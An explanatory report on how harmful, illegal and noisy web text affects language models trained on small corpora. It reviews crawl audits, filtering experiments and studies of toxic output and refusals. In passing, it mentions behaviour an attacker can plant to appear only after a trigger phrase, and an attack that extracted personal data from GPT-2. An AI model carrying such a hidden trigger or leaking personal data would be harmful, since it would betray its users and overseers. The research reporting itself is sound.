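# Why corpus quality matters more in training corpora of a few gigabytes or less

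## The claim and where it comes from

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large collection of examples, called its training corpus. For most models today, software has gathered most of the corpus from the web. Some of this material is abusive or illegal to possess, and a great deal is useless, such as navigation menus, garbled pages and copies of the same article from hundreds of sites. In *Training a T5 Using Lab-sized Resources*, Ciosici and Derczynski (2022) argued that each unwanted item probably does more damage when people have little text to begin with. Once a corpus is down to a few gigabytes, they wrote, its quality matters much more and automatic gathering can lose its advantages. They did not test the idea, but later experiments support parts of it and count against others.

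### From web pages to a corpus

Rather than crawl the web themselves, most developers start from Common Crawl, a free and regularly updated archive of web pages, and cut it down. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for most stages of this process. The team began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which run to the end of 2024.

A snapshot stores each page as code, with the article somewhere among the menus, adverts and cookie notices, so the first job is text extraction. How strictly the software does this changes the result a good deal. The makers of a Portuguese corpus, in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), got about 100 billion tokens from an average crawl when they simply stripped out the markup, and 45 billion when they used a tool that looks for the main text of the page. (A token is the unit of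 text a model reads, a word or part of a word.)

After extraction, the Olmo team had 252.6 billion documents. They removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. They used a classifier to identify each page's language and kept only the English pages. These filters removed 84.6% of the documents. Deduplication then removed three quarters of the rest. The team first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the filtered documents, and then near-copies, which often differ only in a header or footer. This left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the starting number.

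The order of these steps varies. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built a corpus covering more than a thousand languages and deduplicated it before filtering, so that they could train small models to see what each filter did. Language identification was harder for them than for developers who only want English. The software assigns each page a language and a confidence score, and the developer has to choose the minimum score for keeping a page. The best models came from a threshold above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili, which still removed almost 65% of the pages.

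CC100, an older corpus in a hundred languages, went through simpler processing. According to *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024), its makers took twelve snapshots, removed duplicate paragraphs, identified the languages and gave each paragraph a perplexity score as a stand-in for quality. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a low score suggests ordinary, fluent prose.

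At these volumes nobody can read more than a sample. Two slower methods are curation, in which people choose the sources, and targeted crawling, in which people choose a list of websites and software downloads their contents.

### How a model learns from it

During training, the model receives text with something missing, usually the next token, and assigns a probability to every token that could fill the gap. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token in the original text slightly more likely next time. It does this regardless of the text's quality, so a page of abuse makes the model more likely to produce abuse, just as a page of an encyclopaedia makes it more likely to produce encyclopaedic text.

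An epoch is one full pass over the training corpus. Developers with plenty of text need only one. The smaller Olmo 3 model, for example, was trained for one epoch on a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens. When developers have little text, they repeat the corpus, so the model trains on every document several times, including the bad ones.

### What a few gigabytes comes to

Writers on this subject give corpus sizes in gigabytes or tokens. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues, 2022) lists both for several Basque corpora. The Basque part of CC100 is 2,027 MiB and 416 million tokens, or 5.1 bytes per token. The Basque part of mC4, also made from Common Crawl, is 4,387 MiB and 1,004 million tokens, or 4.6 bytes per token. The English web text in *Olmo 3* is 36.5 trillion bytes and about 8 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 bytes per token. At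 these ratios, "a few gigabytes" is roughly half a billion to a billion tokens.

The conversion is rough because different models split words into tokens differently. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced CC100, reports 270 million tokens for the same two gigabytes of Basque.

This uncertainty is negligible compared with the gap between these corpora and the training data of a large model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, which is about 79,000 times the size of the Basque text in CC100.

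### DanT5 and the four steps

The claim takes up three sentences of a short paper by Ciosici and Derczynski. Most of the paper is practical advice on training a language model with a modest laboratory's equipment, such as how much memory to buy, how to connect the graphics processors and which number formats to use. Their example is DanT5, a Danish version of the English model T5, which they trained in two sizes on a single machine with four processors. Training took 91 hours for the model with 60 million parameters and 508 hours for the one with 770 million.

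They trained on the Danish Gigaword Corpus, a curated collection of 1,045 million words. At the average length of a Danish word in FineWeb2, that is between five and six gigabytes, near the top of the range the claim covers. They made ten passes over the corpus because one would have been too little. T5 learns by predicting hidden tokens, and the training program hid a new random 15% on each pass, so the same sentences appeared with different gaps. For comparison, they report a corpus of 7 billion words for a Norwegian T5, and for the English original they give 34 billion tokens in one passage and 1 trillion in another.

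DanT5 is an awkward example of the case for curated text, though, because it started from the parameters of the English T5, which had been trained on a cleaned portion of Common Crawl. Training then continued on a curated Danish corpus, but whatever the English model had learned from the web could carry over.

DanT5's corpus was small because its makers wanted curated text, not because Danish text was scarce. CC100 already held 45.6 GiB of Danish then, nearly 8 billion tokens. They had explained their preference in *The Danish Gigaword Corpus* (Derczynski, Ciosici and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that the Danish section of Common Crawl contained a lot of text that was not Danish, partly because language identification software confuses Danish with Norwegian. They also cited work showing that models trained only on such data soon produce toxic language.

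The 2022 argument has four steps, and the support for them is uneven:

1. Web crawls contain abusive, illegal and otherwise undesirable material. Ciosici and Derczynski cite two studies from 2021, an audit of Common Crawl and a paper on datasets that pair images with text.
2. This material makes models behave harmfully. Here they cite one work, the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender and colleagues, which is a critical survey of the dangers of large models and reports no experiment of its own.
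3. Each unwanted item is "likely" to have a larger effect the smaller the corpus. They cite nothing.
4. Once a corpus is no bigger than a few gigabytes, its quality counts for much more, and the benefits of gathering text automatically "can wane". Again they cite nothing.

They ran no experiment on any of the four. Their only results are loss curves, which track a model's prediction errors during training. The errors fell on both the training text and text held back from training, so the models were still learning and had not begun to memorise the training text at the expense of everything else. Those results are enough for a paper about hardware, but testing the claim would require at least a second DanT5, trained on the same amount of crawled Danish, and some measurement of the text both models produce. The authors also give no reason for drawing the line at a few gigabytes, which is about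 the size of their own corpus.

The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. If two crawls have the same proportion of bad pages and one is a thousand times smaller, each bad page may weigh a thousand times more in the small one, but there are a thousand times fewer of them, so their total weight is the same. For quality to matter more at small sizes, something else must be true, for example that small crawls have a higher proportion of bad pages, or that a few bad pages do harm out of proportion to their share.

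### Three meanings of quality

Ciosici and Derczynski list undesirable, abusive and illegal content in one phrase and add duplicated text in the same sentence. These are different problems, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

Harmful text is hateful, abusive or sexually explicit writing that a developer does not want the model to reproduce. It can be fluent, so a researcher has to look at what the model writes to find out whether it matters.

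Some content is illegal to possess or distribute, with child sexual abuse material the clearest case. Corpus size hardly matters here, because a single item creates the problem however many clean documents surround it. Copyright is a different legal problem, since the text itself may be unobjectionable. *Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a leading Danish model that disappeared from public view after threats of legal action, and a Nordic corpus whose makers never released it, presumably for copyright reasons.

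Most research on "corpus quality" is about noise, meaning text that is useless but not offensive. When Artetxe and colleagues asked native speakers to judge Basque documents, the annotators checked whether each document was in Basque, whether the language was standard and correct, whether passages were missing or disconnected, whether the text was clean, and whether it had any real content. No category covered hate or abuse. To test whether noise matters, researchers normally train models on cleaner and dirtier text and compare their scores on language tasks.

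Automatic quality scores have the same bias. CC100's perplexity score can favour a well-written racist essay over a clumsy recipe. *Olmo 3* trained its quality classifier on instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so the classifier ranks pages by how closely they resemble those. Developers who want to keep out harmful text usually need a separate tool. The JoyAI-LLM Flash pipeline includes a dedicated classifier for sensitive content and also scores each document for such things as accuracy, grammar and web noise.

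### Who still trains on so little text

The largest group is people who work on smaller languages. Penedo and colleagues processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and got text in 1,868 language-script pairs, not counting English. Basque had 4.30 GB, Swahili 3.08 GB and Welsh 2.50 GB. The 80th largest, Central Kurdish, had 2.39 GB. A decade of crawling has therefore produced less than a few gigabytes of text for each of well over a thousand written languages.

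Danish is no longer in this group if model developers accept crawled text, of which it has 150.72 GB. They have much less if they require open licences. Enevoldsen and colleagues count 4.8 billion tokens in their Danish Dynaword corpus, compared with about 26 billion in an open but unlicensed crawl and about 1 billion in the parts of Danish Gigaword that are still available.

Specialist fields can also lack training text, because the useful text is confidential or little was ever written. Researchers sometimes train small models on small corpora on purpose, because it takes little compute. The Olmo team, for example, trained many models of 30 million parameters to decide how to mix its sources. It trained each on 3 billion tokens, a few times the size of the corpora this report covers.

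People who want a model to use rather than study have good reason not to train one from scratch on a corpus this small. Enevoldsen and colleagues took Gemma 3, an open model from Google with a billion parameters, and measured its perplexity on held-out Danish text, where lower is better. On a standard collection of Danish sentences, it scored 16.0 without further training and 14.2 after continued training on Danish Gigaword. A model of the same design trained only on Danish Gigaword scored 48.8, about three times worse than Gemma 3 without the continued training. A small corpus used in a working model today is therefore likely to be the last text the model is trained on, after a very large amount of web text that somebody else collected. DanT5 was also built this way.

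## What harmful and illegal material web crawls contain

The first of the four steps has the most evidence. Auditors have found hate speech and pornography in raw crawls and in corpora that developers had already filtered. Estimates of the share of pages containing such material range from about one in twenty to one in two thousand, mostly because auditors count different things.

### The 2021 audit

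Ciosici and Derczynski cite Luccioni and Viviano's audit of Common Crawl, *What's in the Box?* (2021). Luccioni and Viviano randomly sampled 1% of the files in the November and December 2020 crawl, which held 2.6 billion pages, because their hardware could handle no more. Filtering by language left 5,835,339 pages, about 115 GB of text.

They ran three hate speech detectors over these pages. The simplest flagged any page with three or more words or phrases from Hatebase, a database of slurs, which came to 6.38% of pages. HateSonar, a statistical classifier that uses word frequencies and similar features, flagged 4.02%. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on Twitter and Reddit posts, flagged 5.24%.

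The totals are close, but the detectors often flagged different pages because each used a different definition of hate, either learned or written down by its makers. When Luccioni and Viviano read samples, they found that the word list caught racial slurs, while HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

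The share of pages the word list flags also depends on an arbitrary threshold. At least one listed term appeared on 17.78% of pages, and ten or more appeared on 1.16%. Luccioni and Viviano don't report how many of the flagged pages were actually hateful.

Sexual content was measured only with a list of words taken from adult websites, and no other detector was found to compare it with. At least one term from the list appeared on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%.

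### Whether perplexity filtering helps

Many developers rank pages by perplexity, and Luccioni and Viviano tested whether this also keeps out harmful text. Developers first train a small language model on clean text, usually Wikipedia. The model then assigns a probability to every token in each web page, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a page whose tokens get a probability of 1 in 50 on average has a perplexity of 50. Developers keep the pages with low perplexity.

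Luccioni and Viviano scored every page in their sample and split the sample into three equal groups.

| Share of pages flagged | All pages | Best-scoring third | Worst-scoring third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| 3 or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| 1 or more sexual terms | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% |
| 3 or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
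| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Keeping only the best third of pages would cut the share with ten or more sexual terms by 89%. Those pages are probably made up of links and search keywords, which look nothing like Wikipedia. The share with at least one sexual term would fall by only 23%, possibly because many of those pages are ordinary prose that happens to use such a term.

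Filtering removes little of the hate speech, evidently because much of it is fluent enough to pass. The share that HateSonar flags falls by 14% and the share that the word list flags falls by 3%, while the share that DELIMIT flags rises by 10%.

### Audits of newer and filtered corpora

None of these detectors reliably separates pages that promote hatred from pages that report on it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to count the two separately by having OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 is the cleaned portion of Common Crawl used to train the English T5, and FineWeb is a newer filtered English corpus. GPT-4 Omni labeled a page "toxic" if it promoted something harmful and "topical" if it only discussed it.

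| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The filtered corpora have much less pornography than the raw crawl but slightly more of both kinds of page about hate, because quality filters remove shopping pages and leave a higher proportion of news and discussion. FineWeb is almost as toxic overall as unfiltered Common Crawl, largely because of pages in the self-harm category, most of which are about extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts.

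The 0.2% found here is lower than the 4% to 6% found in 2021 partly because topical pages are counted separately. That can't explain the whole gap, since toxic and topical pages about hate and violence together make up only 1.4% of Common Crawl. GPT-4 Omni also makes mistakes. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, it found 61% of those promoting hate or violence, and 73% of the pages it put in that category belonged there.

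In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist and hateful documents in Dolma, a filtered corpus of 3 trillion tokens used to train earlier Olmo models. They used several language models to check whether each of 200,000 randomly chosen documents met any of three definitions of extremism, then used GPT-4o mini to recheck the documents flagged. About 200 documents were flagged in both rounds, depending on the model used in the first.

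Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the remaining documents. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and six more were hate speech. The others included news reports about terrorism and political arguments from outside Europe and North America that she couldn't judge without more context. If about half of the remaining documents are extremist or hateful, Dolma has roughly one such document in 2,000. Nikolaev and Mattheis call this a lower bound because they had no good way to check the documents that the models rejected in the first round. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only 30 texts.

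Even in a small corpus, these small percentages amount to many documents. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) gives 4 KB as the average size of a FineWeb document, so a 4 GB corpus would hold about a million of them. Of these, 500 would be extremist or hateful at Dolma's rate, and 39,000 would be toxic in some way at FineWeb's rate.

Those rates are for English and may be wrong for other languages. Altemir Marinas and her colleagues built a searchable index of filtered web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. The Swiss German part was only 113 MB, yet searches for 53 German insults and slurs returned an average of about 15 hits each. They didn't estimate how much of the text was hateful, and a word search can't do that. For example, the top results in the German part for a rude way of saying "shut up" included a parody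 wiki and a shop selling a mug printed with the phrase.

Chinese web text is far worse. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled the Chinese part of one Common Crawl snapshot a year from 2021 to 2026. They found the character sequences that recur most often and had a model categorize those of three or more characters. In the 2026 snapshot, 79.52% of these sequences, weighted by frequency, fell into what they classed as pollution, meaning pornography, gambling, gaming and video spam, or meaningless fragments. Pornography alone made up 68.72%. The total had been 62.90% in 2023 and 34.83% in 2024, so the amount of pollution a developer has to deal with depends heavily on the year of the snapshot.

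The Chinese part of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, scored 83.38%, and that of mC4 scored 25.41%. Five corpora built specifically for Chinese, from trusted sources or with stricter filters, all scored below 1%. These percentages are not shares of pages, and the method probably overstates the problem because most ordinary Chinese words are only one or two characters long and spam repeats the same long phrases. The scores are more useful for comparing corpora. The difference between them is good evidence that general-purpose multilingual processing can fail badly in a particular language, although much of what it let through was spam and only some of it was harmful text.

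Hand-picked corpora can contain harmful material too. The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train models on 100 million words or fewer, which is well under a gigabyte. According to its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the standard corpus was more toxic than those used for larger models such as BERT, even though it was supposed to suit a child. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, so this comparison is between two curated corpora. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) checked 200 sentences that a detector had flagged as toxic and found that the vast majority contained slurs or very aggressive language. The organisers have since released a detoxified version of the corpus.

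### What blocklists remove by mistake

C4 excludes every document that contains a word from a public list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter and found that it had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens, because long documents have more chances to contain a listed word.

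They sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are approximate, but the gap is too wide for labelling errors alone to explain.

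Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters, including C4's word list and the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The usual error rate is probably lower, because the researchers picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. Still, a developer who filters a small corpus with these tools should expect to lose a good deal of harmless text.

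### Why Common Crawl leaves it in

Common Crawl could remove some of this material before anyone downloads it, but it has decided not to. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed its director and main engineer in 2023. The director argued that any page might be valuable to somebody. A researcher measuring hate speech in a particular country, for example, needs the crawl to include it. The director also argued that anyone who wants to change how a model behaves should do it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

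An older post on Common Crawl's blog makes the same case for keeping spam, because people need it to build spam filters. It adds that the organisation lacked the resources to check a filter's accuracy. Staff do step in when the crawler gets stuck in a network of linked junk pages, which could otherwise fill most of a crawl.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, writes that its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what a website's owner doesn't want crawled, and that staff act on takedown requests from page owners. Staff can't edit archive files after publication without breaking them, so they leave those pages out of later crawls and hide them from the public search tools. Common Crawl also publishes a registry of opt-out requests.

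It isn't clear how much removal requests achieve. PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* describes emails between Common Crawl and a Danish rights organisation that had asked in July 2024 for its members' work to be taken out. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about half of it had been removed. This is hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit, unless "removed" meant hidden from the search tools. In that case, a developer who downloads the old files still gets the text. Removal also depends on the owner asking, and the owner of a racist website has no reason to ask, so whoever builds the corpus has to remove the harmful text.

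### Illegal material

Developers can debate how much harmful text is tolerable, but a single item that is illegal to possess is a problem in a corpus of any size. If anything, the developer of a small corpus is better off, because a smaller sample from the same source will contain fewer illegal items on average, and people can check a larger share of it.

Child sexual abuse material is the most serious case, and it is mainly a problem for image corpora. Common Crawl collects the code of web pages and rarely any pictures, so a text corpus made from it shouldn't contain abuse images. It could contain links to them, or written material that some countries also ban. Developers of image corpora, including the makers of LAION-400M, use the picture addresses and captions in Common Crawl to find images. Baack cites an audit that found a significant amount of offensive content in LAION-400M after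 filtering. The image-and-text study that Ciosici and Derczynski cite also concerns this kind of corpus, so it provides little evidence about the risk in a text-only corpus.

In a letter of 22 April to Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that it scans public web data for known abuse material before training its models. In 2025 it detected 1,098,047 possible items, removed them and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. People at Amazon then reviewed the items and confirmed 4,376, and the company withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

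So 99.60% of the flagged items were false positives, and only about one in 250 was real. The detector's false positive rate is a different figure. It is the share of all harmless items that the detector flagged, and it is unknown because Amazon doesn't say how many items it scanned. If Amazon had scanned 100 billion, for example, the detector would have wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 91,000. Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the material it looks for is rare enough.

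Without the total, nobody can also use the 4,376 confirmed items to estimate how many a smaller crawl would contain. The letter doesn't specify whether the items were images or text. Most were probably images, because software that looks for "known" material usually compares files with digital fingerprints of pictures and videos that investigators have already identified.

False alarms on this scale cause problems outside the company. In January, child safety officials said in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could stop the police from finding offenders and victims. In April, Amazon said it had since supplied the web addresses it had for the confirmed items.

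Web crawls also contain personal data, such as phone numbers. This data is not illegal in itself, but whether a developer may use it depends on the country, the purpose and sometimes the wishes of the person concerned. Sebastian (2022), in *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, explained that the crawler follows only public links, fills in no forms and samples each site rather than trying to copy all of it. But people post many personal details on public pages. Altemir Marinas and her colleagues cite an attack in which researchers recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from the language model GPT-2 just by querying it.

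The usual filters don't target personal information or copyrighted text. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of their filters. It categorized 33.9% of the sentences it flagged as unsafe under privacy and 34.7% under intellectual property. These results call for some caution, since the two students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences flagged by Llama Guard and two similar classifiers. Dodge and colleagues thought C4 likely contained both personal information and copyrighted text, but did not measure either.

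Pirated works are even harder to find automatically, because a pirated copy of a novel has the same words as a licensed one. The developer has to know where the copy came from and on what terms it was obtained. People who choose their sources can check this in advance, which gives curated corpora and targeted crawls an advantage over a general crawl. Developers have to deal with copyright whatever the size of the corpus, as the makers of the Danish model found when it disappeared after legal threats.

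Some speech is illegal only in certain countries. Germany prosecutes Holocaust denial, while the United States protects it. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that Britain doesn't ban extremist views as such, but officially defines extremism so that the government can avoid giving extremists money or a platform. Much of the pornography and gambling spam that Zhang and colleagues found is illegal in mainland China but legal in many other places. Such laws may also affect what a crawler finds. None of the 30 texts that Mattheis read was jihadist propaganda, possibly because online platforms follow official lists of banned terrorist groups and had already taken it down.

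## What harmful text does to a model's behaviour

Ciosici and Derczynski next claim that harmful text in a corpus makes a model behave harmfully. Experiments support this for base models, which have had only their first training on a large corpus. These models write more abuse when the corpus contains more of it. But developers usually train a model further before anyone uses it, and in some experiments a model that had seen a lot of abuse was easier to correct than one that had seen very little.

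### How abuse gets from the corpus to the output

A base model continues a text roughly the way similar texts continue in its corpus. Suppose 1,000 sentences in the corpus share a certain opening, and 20 of them end in an insult. A model that has learned these proportions will produce an insult about 2% of the time when someone types that opening. If the developer adds another 20 sentences that have the same opening and end in an insult, the rate rises to almost 4%.

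People ask models for a lot of text, so they may well encounter insults even if only 2 per cent of continuations contain one. Over 25 continuations, the chance of at least one insult is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

Hateful prompts usually lead to hateful text, even when hate is rare in the training corpus. A model can therefore write harmless text for most users and still continue a racist rant fluently.

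### Measuring toxic output

Researchers usually call such output "toxic". To measure it, they have a model complete a set of prompts and score the completions. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of unfinished passages of web text that tend to draw toxic completions from GPT-2. ToxiGen is a set of toxic and harmless machine-written statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Researchers use these statements as prompts and to test whether a model can tell which are toxic.

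Most of the scores come from Perspective, an online tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, trained on forum comments that people had rated for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The reported toxicity depends heavily on how researchers combine the scores. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different classifier to score 25 short continuations of each prompt, and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. As the arithmetic above shows, that share can be 40% when only 2% of the continuations are toxic.

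These tests have several limitations. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) notes that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who rated its comments. Its owner can change it at any time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Both prompt collections are in English, so they are little help to someone training a Basque model. A model can also pass the tests but still give dangerous advice in polite language, or contain behaviour that an attacker planted to appear only after a trigger phrase.

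### What happens when developers filter it out

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on several versions of C4. They left out C4's usual blocklist, scored each document with Perspective and removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
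|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering clearly reduces a base model's toxic output, but it takes a lot of filtering. Removing the most toxic 2% of the text had no measurable effect, and halving toxic output meant removing 39%. Cutting toxic output by about a quarter meant removing 21% of the text with C4's own blocklist, but only 14% with Perspective.

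The filtered models were also worse at recognising toxic text, which matters to anyone building a moderation tool, and slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the second loss may come from having less text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% improved the answers. But they trained each version only once, so differences of a percentage point or two could be chance. They also used Perspective both to filter the text and to score the output, which probably makes the filter look better than it is.

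Another experiment suggests that choosing sources by hand may not avoid the problem. It used the Pile, a corpus of 22 hand-selected sources that include books, academic papers and some Common Crawl text. Removing the books, 7% of the corpus, reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while removing the Common Crawl text, 27% of the corpus, reduced it by only 2.1%. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source, presumably because novels contain sex, swearing and insults. A curated corpus with a lot of fiction may therefore produce a base model that generates a fair amount of toxic text.

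### Adding 4chan on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues studied what happens if developers keep harmful text and correct the model afterwards. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and obscenity. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points. Even the 0% version was trained on some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues rated 2.1% of C4's pages toxic.

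The researchers tried several corrections. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful and avoid toxic content. Another was steering, which does not change the model's parameters. They found the components whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text, then pushed that activity in the harmless direction while the model wrote. They also tried two common kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

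The table compares the models trained on data with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Loss measures prediction errors on ordinary web text, so a rise means the correction has damaged the model.

| Correction | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
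| Instruction in prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the cleaner model without correction, as Ciosici and Derczynski would expect. But after any of the corrections, it is the less toxic of the two on both tests.

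Some of this advantage comes with worse predictions of ordinary text. Strong steering nearly doubles the 4chan model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on such text, from about 14 to 25. Comparing models with similar losses makes more sense. Medium steering damages the 4chan model about as much as strong steering damages the cleaner one. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but very slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The results for weak steering and DPO are more convincing, because the 4chan model does better on both tests and its loss is hardly any higher.

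Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, although it stayed below that of the cleaner model. After DPO or supervised fine-tuning, it was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment, and would recommend far less than 25%.

General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so these models were too weak for MMLU to be very informative. Their average on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%.

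### Why exposure might help

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so some directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs others. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on very little toxic text never develops a separate direction for toxicity, and that this makes toxicity hard to suppress without disturbing other concepts.

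The researchers define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy experiment, they trained tiny models to represent 12 artificial features in four dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable in this setup, and average entanglement can't be lower than 0.43 even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible. Most features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features that the researchers had made rare were more entangled, but became less so as the researchers added more examples of them.

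The evidence from the real models is weaker. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, which they later steered. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. They put more weight on the 4chan model having more heads with very high accuracy, because steering uses only the best 30 of 384. These results fit their explanation but don't rule out others.

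It also leaves open whether the model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain number of toxic examples. The two rose together in this experiment because the amount of C4 text stayed the same. The distinction matters for a small corpus, where a 10% share contains far fewer examples.

### Refusing harmful requests

Filtering can also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with such requests. Every model had learned to refuse them in post-training and had then trained on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. A model pretrained on an unfiltered corpus complied with 38.8% of the requests, while one pretrained only on documents with the best safety rating complied with 43.8%.

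Maini and colleagues think the second model never learned to handle harmful material because its training data contained none. They got better results when another model rewrote the harmful documents to explain what was wrong with them. Compliance fell to 33.6%, then to 25.1% when they added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and to 20.0% with texts on moral education.

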